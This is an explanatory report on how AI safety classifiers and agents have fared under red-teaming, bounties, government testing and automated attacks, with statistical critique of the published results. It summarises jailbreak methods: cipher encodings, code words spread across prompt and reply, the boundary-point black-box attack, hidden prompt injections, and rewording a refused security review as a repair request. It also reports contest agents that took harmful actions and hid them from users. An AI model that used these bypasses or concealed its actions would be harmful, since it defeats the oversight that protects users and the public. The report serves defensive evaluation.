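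The training examples may cost an attacker far more than the computation. The WMDP questions and training texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous material to be harder to obtain than these stand-ins. A filtered model has to learn the subject rather than recover it, so the attacker might spend the most on expert work. Knowledge came back in TAR models after training on harmless text, so an attacker could avoid much of that expense.

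## How did classifier safeguards on deployed models fare as testing grew?

Keeping a model's weights secret protects it from most retraining attacks and lets the developer add safeguard classifiers that users can't remove. Since 2024, Anthropic has had outside attackers test one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, in a series of trials. These attackers had far larger budgets than the 800 queries per scenario that Nasr and colleagues used to beat most small detectors.

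Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, or block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many examples of both kinds. They then translated and reworded the examples, put some into the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier rescores the reply after every token and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold, so it has to predict from an unfinished reply whether the whole would be harmful.

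Anthropic designed the system mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, because building a weapon takes many steps and someone without training would need help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the steps are independent and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the rate their most successful participant achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step project would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could retry failed steps, so the true chance would be higher.

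### The private bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic first ran a private bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for weaknesses they find, on prototype classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to look for a single technique that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 of those invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

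An automated grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards and gave points for matching technical details. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the unprotected model's average score. The reward for a report rose with the number of questions answered. For most of the program, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports had mostly exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long replies that scored points because of their length.

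One report at first appeared to answer every question, but the researchers excluded it because a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Excluding it is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but an attacker could benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

The classifiers did much more than refusal training. When the researchers replayed a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. (The first figure is probably low because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers.)

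The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for ordinary use. Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In a static test of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The bounty participants had never attacked this new version.

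The public demonstration then ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports the results. Anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Claude graded each answer by checking whether it shared enough details with an answer from an unprotected model. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Its staff decided which successful techniques were general enough to count as universal.

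| | Private bounty on the prototype | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours of work | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Largest prize on offer | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Participants who answered every question with one technique or several | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the demonstration, which represented about 2,600 hours of work if participants kept a steady pace. Four participants passed on the sixth and seventh days, by which time the total had passed 300,000 chats. One of the four used a universal jailbreak. Another used one that Anthropic called borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and adjust the technique for some other questions.

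The two results do not show that the prototype was stronger than the demonstration system. If universal jailbreaks occurred randomly at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4,720/3,700), or 28%. The hours are also estimates from usage logs, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 for the private bounty.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who repeatedly triggered them. The grader made the demonstration harder by wrongly refusing to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic estimated that this changed the outcome of only 0.26%.

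Later summaries sometimes merge the bug bounty and the public demonstration. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak, but that result came from the public demonstration.

### Government testers and the first release

In May 2025, Anthropic opened a new invitation-only bounty to test updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that initially covered only biological weapons, and moved the bounty to that model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that the bounty and other tests had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that Anthropic had identified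 fixes for them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, tested the same line of classifiers. Anthropic gave their staff unprotected versions of its models, the classifiers' scores and internal documents about the safeguards, none of which bounty participants had. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two bodies found a range of weaknesses before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. One of these led the company to redesign the system instead of fixing only that flaw.

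Anthropic concluded that bounties and small expert teams complement each other, because bounties bring in many varied reports while expert teams find subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to spot. Anthropic did not report how many hours the government teams worked, so readers cannot tell how much of the teams' success came from skill and how much from access.

### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

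*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described the weakness behind many of the successful attacks. The original system checked the prompt and the reply separately, so attackers could hide harmful meaning that was apparent only when the two were read together. For example, a reply full of code words may look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the prompt.

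Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of difficult science questions when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive worse advice. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

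The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt while the model is still generating the reply. It replaced both older classifiers and cost 50% more to run.

To save money, they next built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms use some extra computation but do not block the user.

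The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the protected model has already computed. At token t, the probe calculates

z_t = w · a_t + b,

where a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are numbers learned in training. It then averages z over 16 neighboring tokens, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm, and converts the average z̄_t to a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z̄_t)).

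Such a probe is awkward to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must judge it token by token. The opening of a harmful exchange is often harmless, so Cunningham and colleagues weight the error at each token in proportion to e^(z̄_t). In a harmful exchange, this puts most of the weight on tokens that already look harmful and very little on the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, it heavily penalizes confident false alarms, which helps because a single alarm can cut off the entire reply.

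A probe is very cheap. In one example the researchers worked out for an open model, it needed about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. It also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier, and the decision depends on

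0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Participants in successive bounties attacked all four versions. Each time they had eight questions, and an answer again needed half the detail of an unprotected model's answer to pass the grader. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Relative computing cost |
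|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5% |

(For the cascade, the zero may reflect a stricter standard. Cunningham and colleagues state only that no attack answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's.)

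The final system clearly brings savings, and it flagged only 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic. The evidence that it is harder to break is much weaker.

### Are the newer versions harder to break?

Anthropic wrote that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half, which matches the rates in the table. But 13 and 2 are small numbers. Suppose that the two systems were equally easy to break per query. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in its test. The chance that no more than two did so is

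Σ C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15−k), summed over k from 0 to 2,

which is about 0.25. A gap this large in the exchange classifier's favor would therefore appear in one comparison out of four even if it were no better at all. The same calculation for the oldest and the final systems gives 0.15.

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems had the same rate, the chance of so few would be about 4.5%. This is some evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps, but the calculation probably overstates its strength because it treats vulnerabilities as independent, and one skilled participant can find several related ones.

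Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For the cascade and the final system, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their scoring guides, and raised the top prize to $35,000, all of which should have helped attackers. It also stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which may have led them to send more queries for each weakness they found. It lowered the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so participants had less reason to report attacks that were high-risk but not universal. These last two changes could have lowered the measured rate without making the system stronger.

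Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work by one typical participant. The oldest system had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. If the final system had been equally easy to break, participants would have found 1.1 on average in 198,000 queries, and none about a third of the time.

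The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues note is longer than the quickest discovery for any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if all are equally difficult. The researchers warn that such times depend heavily on how much testing a system received, and they prefer the rate per query.

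The cascade is the clearest example of a bounty missing successful attacks. Participants sent 569,000 queries without finding an attack that answered all eight questions in full detail, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and add that finding the jailbreaks took substantial effort and automated tools.

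### Automated attacks on layered defenses

Until early 2026, every publicly known universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers had relied at least partly on human attackers. That February, the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. The attacker had black-box access and could see only whether each query was blocked.

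The attack succeeded against the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 27, 2025, and against the input classifier for GPT-5 earlier that month. The researchers then asked biological questions they had not used to develop the attack and measured the share of expected technical details in the replies. Before the attack, that share was 0% on both systems.

| Target | Queries to develop the attack | Cost of queries | Average score | Best score in 50 queries per question |
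|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with basic follow-up prompting | 660,000 | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

(The averages leave out empty replies.) Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

The researchers had also tried the attack on a simple classifier made by prompting a small language model. The attack needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries to beat it, and more than twenty times as many to beat the deployed classifiers. Random changes in the style of Best-of-N failed even against the simple classifier.

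The low prices cover only the queries. The institute's staff spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. The automated attack targeted only the classifiers, so the staff also used a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals. Their accounts were exempt from bans, whereas the companies would probably have banned ordinary accounts for sending so many blocked queries.

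Once someone has developed such an attack, however, running it again takes little human work. The automated attack used 660,000 queries against Claude, slightly fewer than the 695,000 that bounty participants sent to the oldest system in Anthropic's comparison. Those participants found four universal jailbreaks, which they estimated took an average of 27 hours each. The automated attack was therefore not obviously more efficient per query than people were, although it probably faced newer classifiers.

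The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both developed specific countermeasures. Its test of Claude also took place four days before Anthropic began its trial of the final system with the probe. The published result therefore doesn't show whether the attack would work on that system.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, found a similar gap using a defense that anyone can inspect. They added classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of an open model, Qwen3-14B. An existing attack that rewords requests to make them more persuasive succeeded on 0% of clearly harmful requests, with 40 attempts at each. Their own attack, designed for layered defenses, succeeded on 71%. Developing it took 507 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

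The researchers gave the defense an advantage by letting it refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could. But the attacker could also tell which layer had blocked a query, an advantage that McKenzie and colleagues recommend removing by making all refusals look alike. They also warn that human red teaming with a time limit, such as Anthropic's private bounty, could make a system seem much more secure than it is.

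### Monitoring across queries

A classifier that judges each exchange separately gives the attacker a fresh chance with each one. UK AISI therefore advises companies to also look for suspicious patterns across many queries. Its own attack would have been conspicuous because it triggered a very large number of blocks while it was learning.

Suppose the classifiers blocked half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed any account after 100 blocks. The attacker would then need 3,300 accounts. Closing accounts can thus make an attack much more expensive without improving the classifiers' accuracy.

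Counting blocks alone would also flag honest customers. If a business sent a million harmless queries and the classifiers wrongly blocked 0.05% of them, it would accumulate 500 blocks. A monitoring system has to consider what share of an account's queries the classifiers block and whether the blocked queries resemble each other. It also has to link accounts that belong to the same attacker.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4, describes several measures that supplement the live classifiers. Slower monitors examine conversations afterward. They can be more accurate than the live classifiers because nobody is waiting for a reply, but they can't stop the first harmful answer, and privacy rules limit what they can examine. Contractors also search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When Anthropic learns of a new one,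 it generates many similar examples and retrains the classifiers on them, aiming to finish within days or weeks.

Most of the published figures come from tests without these measures. Bounty participants had permission to attack, and the UK institute's accounts were exempt from bans. The tests therefore show how hard it is to find a jailbreak when the company does not intervene, which is easier than finding one while hiding from the company.

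Anthropic's current bounty, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, is also meant to test the monitoring and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to describe any jailbreak without permission, even one Anthropic has fixed. Outsiders therefore rely on Anthropic for information about how well the monitoring works.

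Monitoring is least effective against attackers who develop their attacks on other systems. McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a different set of classifiers, which they ran themselves, and then used it on their main defense. It succeeded on 33% of the harmful requests with only 40 queries each, so the defender would have had few blocked queries to notice. They suggest that companies avoid publicly releasing their classifiers or closely related ones. The method would not have worked against an output classifier that checks the reply as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does.

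## What did public contests and public release reveal, and what counts as a break?

Anthropic's private bounty and its public demonstration each drew a few hundred active participants. In March 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, opened a month-long contest that drew nearly 2,000.

### Two contests against AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break stated rules, for example by getting an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. Agents are models that can use tools such as patient databases or shopping sites. The contest had 44 simulated workplaces and agents built on 22 models from eight developers. Participants could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. They got immediate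 feedback, did not know which model they were attacking, and competed for $171,800 in prizes.

Contest participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and participants obtained every kind of forbidden behavior they were asked to produce. Hidden instructions had an average success rate of 27.1% per session, compared with 5.7% for direct argument.

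The organizers then measured how success grows with the number of queries. For each model-scenario pair, they chose up to five successful attacks, 4,700 in all, and ran them on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With 10 queries, the rate approached 100% for most models. Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were not part of the contest.

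An attacker starting from nothing would need far more than ten queries. Participants had made about 380 attempts for every attack that the organizers kept, and the counts of one, 10 or 100 queries do not include those attempts. But other attackers can reuse a successful attack with little effort. One template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

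Gray Swan later held a contest limited to prompt injection, again with government institutes and AI companies. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

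In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final message. This rule lowered the reported success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also met the concealment requirement. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published figures imply harmful actions in about 2% of attempts, four times the reported success rate. A user who reads the final message might catch the actions that the agent didn't hide, but perhaps too late to undo a payment.

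Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. They made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants would have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios instead of 35%. The successes were therefore concentrated in the easier scenarios, although participants also chose where to spend their attempts.

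For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts and showed no sign of leveling off. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so slightly altered copies of a working attack counted again. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The steady rise in successes therefore does not mean that participants kept finding new weaknesses at a constant rate.

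The organizers also tried 2,679 successful attacks again, this time on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected on weak ones could therefore record a success rate of zero.

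Attackers in the contest had some unrealistic advantages, because they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they could put their text in only one place, and the agent took only one turn. Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026 and then opened a larger bounty on agents as companies actually deploy them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

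OpenAI's bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons give outsiders much less to study. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes terms that place all prompts, replies and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Participants can't publish what they found, so the public depends on OpenAI for any results.

### What testers found before Fable 5's release

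On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of security organizations with some safeguards removed. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request they flag.

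Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. The *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, shows that most of this work targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. The table covers the main tests of the cybersecurity safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
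|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No help with harmful single-message requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |
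| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some multi-step attacks |

The unnamed partner and the UK institute both tested the launch version of the safeguards. No attack in the partner's static test succeeded, but the institute's staff got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities within a few hours. With about two more days, they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish long tasks. They warned that these times do not measure the safeguards' strength relative to others, because they were still adapting their methods to long tasks.

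By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a true rate of one per 330 hours. Anthropic also listed reasons for caution. Participants in the bounties had no programmatic access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule limited attempts on Fable 5 itself. The company expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not claim that they were unbreakable.

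### The bypass and the export controls

Soon after the release, Anthropic disputed one public claim of a jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. A report by Amazon researchers had much larger consequences. According to Techzine, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with publicly known vulnerabilities and asked for a security review, which it refused. When they asked it to repair the code instead, it did so, and after a few more requests it also wrote test scripts, so the attack budget was only a short conversation. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* (2026), Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the issue with US officials.

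On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

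The order cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and said the officials had described the evidence only verbally. The best-documented account of the government's reasons is therefore Anthropic's, and Anthropic opposed the decision.

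Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

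This is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If researchers try a bypass only on easy, known vulnerabilities, weaker models will match the results even if the bypass would also work on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it has not published a test on harder code.

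Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped establish bug bounties, went further and said no jailbreak had occurred. According to Techzine, she claimed to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report. She argued that defenders find, fix and test vulnerabilities every day, so a model that refuses this work hurts them. She also argued that the controls would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to Chinese models or others with downloadable weights. More than a hundred security experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the restrictions.

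The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that the remaining answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

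The 99% figure measures how well the classifier stops one known technique, not how well it would stop an attacker who adapts that technique to the classifier. Classifiers often produce the same result for the same text, so an attacker would probably have to reword the request to exploit the remaining 1%.

The bounty's tests required offensive work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and breaking into a system. A participant who only got the model to find and fix known vulnerabilities would not have completed such a task, which may explain why 100,000 attempts did not turn up a bypass that takes a few ordinary requests. The bounty's definition of a break seems to have differed from the government's, and a bigger bounty with the same tasks would not have resolved that difference.

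Anthropic had reduced the risk of missed attacks partly by accepting many false alarms, most clearly in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Research in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the post reports no results from people trying to break it. The old classifier's results may not apply to the new one, since attackers can now disguise requests in many more permitted topics.

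### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band of requests a safety margin, and for Fable 5 it made the margin wider than for any earlier model. Anthropic uses the margin to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but the request lies within the safety margin or is at most ambiguous.
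- A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains a specific kind of clearly harmful help and little else.
- A universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of harmful help.

The June 30 post classed all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, which mostly fits the Amazon bypass. In a more detailed list from early July, Anthropic treats finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk work within the margin. But it puts writing exploits in a higher-risk group that the classifiers should block, and Fable 5 wrote a simple one.

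The label fits the UK institute's results less well. Before launch, its staff obtained answers about exploiting vulnerabilities and sometimes several steps of a malicious attack, which sounds closer to a narrow harmful jailbreak by Anthropic's definitions. The company may have meant only jailbreaks that people reported after the release, or it may have judged that the answers gave attackers little help.

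The definition of "universal" also varies. The launch announcement defined a universal jailbreak as a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, while the system card defined it as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". Anthropic's earlier chemical and biological bounties used a fixed list of questions. A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the tasks and how many of them an attack had to complete.

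### Scoring severity

In the same July post, Anthropic proposed a four-part Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Part | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many kinds of target and task | It works on a single vulnerability |
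| Ease of weaponization | It works within one or two tries | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a severe new vulnerability in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

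The proposal gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high. If a model found it today, the score would be zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would also get CJS-0, since weaker models produced the same results.

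The rule makes sense for judging how much harm one jailbreak adds. It also means a jailbreak's score can fall because another company has released a capable model with weaker safeguards. If every developer used this baseline, each could correctly report that its own jailbreaks added little, even as the help attackers could get from all models combined kept growing.

Adding the four parts can also underrate an attack that takes months of specialist work. Such an attack scores low on discoverability, and possibly on ease of weaponization, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could afford it. The UK institute's automated attack on deployed classifiers took its staff months to develop. The proposal allows reviewers to raise the level for such a case but doesn't require them to.

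Developers would normally score jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Both writers have reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. They propose an independent organization that would receive reports, score them by published rules, tell every affected company and publish totals. They point out that Anthropic now lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, while its program for reporting chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks still requires one. They attribute the difference to outside pressure after the export controls.

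### Does a jailbroken model stay useful?

Capability gain depends partly on how well the model works after an attacker has broken its safeguards. Some jailbreaks make the model worse at the task, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues observed a large jailbreak tax in two attacks on Claude Opus 4.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested whether developers can rely on this effect. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, mostly methods that bounty participants and government testers had used against real safeguards. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from four biology tests. For each jailbreak the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They measured

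relative loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without jailbreak.

By this measure, Claude Opus 4 had lost 56% and 34% of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond under the two attacks. In the new tests, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%.

The main reason seems to be that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks put the question and answer into a cipher. Haiku 4.5 often could not decode the text, while the larger models could. This may also explain much of the difference from the older result, since Claude Opus 4 is an earlier model and the two attacks on it also relied on disguise. Complex ciphers that got past the classifier still reduced the newer models' accuracy by about a third.

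The UK institute's automated attack barely reduced the models' capability, probably because it leaves the question unchanged. Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's deployed classifiers and then tried it with 25 harmful biology requests on three protected models. The classifier failed to block 92% to 100% of the exchanges, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy on the test questions. The researchers work at Anthropic, so they had little reason to exaggerate the result. They recommend that developers not rely on attacks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

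The evidence is weaker for work that takes many steps. Averaged over all models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, and 12.0% on the biology questions from WMDP, which mostly test recall. In a preliminary experiment, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40% when it acted as an agent. A cyberattack is closer to that experiment than to a multiple-choice test, so a jailbroken model that answers single questions well may still carry out an attack poorly.

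## Why do small tests keep giving false assurance?

In most of these cases, the developers' figures were correct for the attacks they had tried, but later attacks were much stronger. Researchers who defended image classifiers went through the same cycle before chatbots became common, and they worked out in some detail why their tests had failed.

### The precedent from image classifiers

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier choose the wrong category. To find one, an attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this up to thousands of times.

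*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defenses that a leading conference had accepted that year. The developers of all nine had claimed robustness to attackers with white-box access. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to the attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

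A gradient can become useless in several ways. The defense may process the picture with a step that has no usable gradient, change it at random, or run such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Each problem has a remedy. If f is the classifier and g is a processing step that barely alters the picture, the attacker runs the whole defense but ignores g when calculating the gradient:

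gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws to counter random changes, and rewrites the problem in other variables to remove a long chain of computations.

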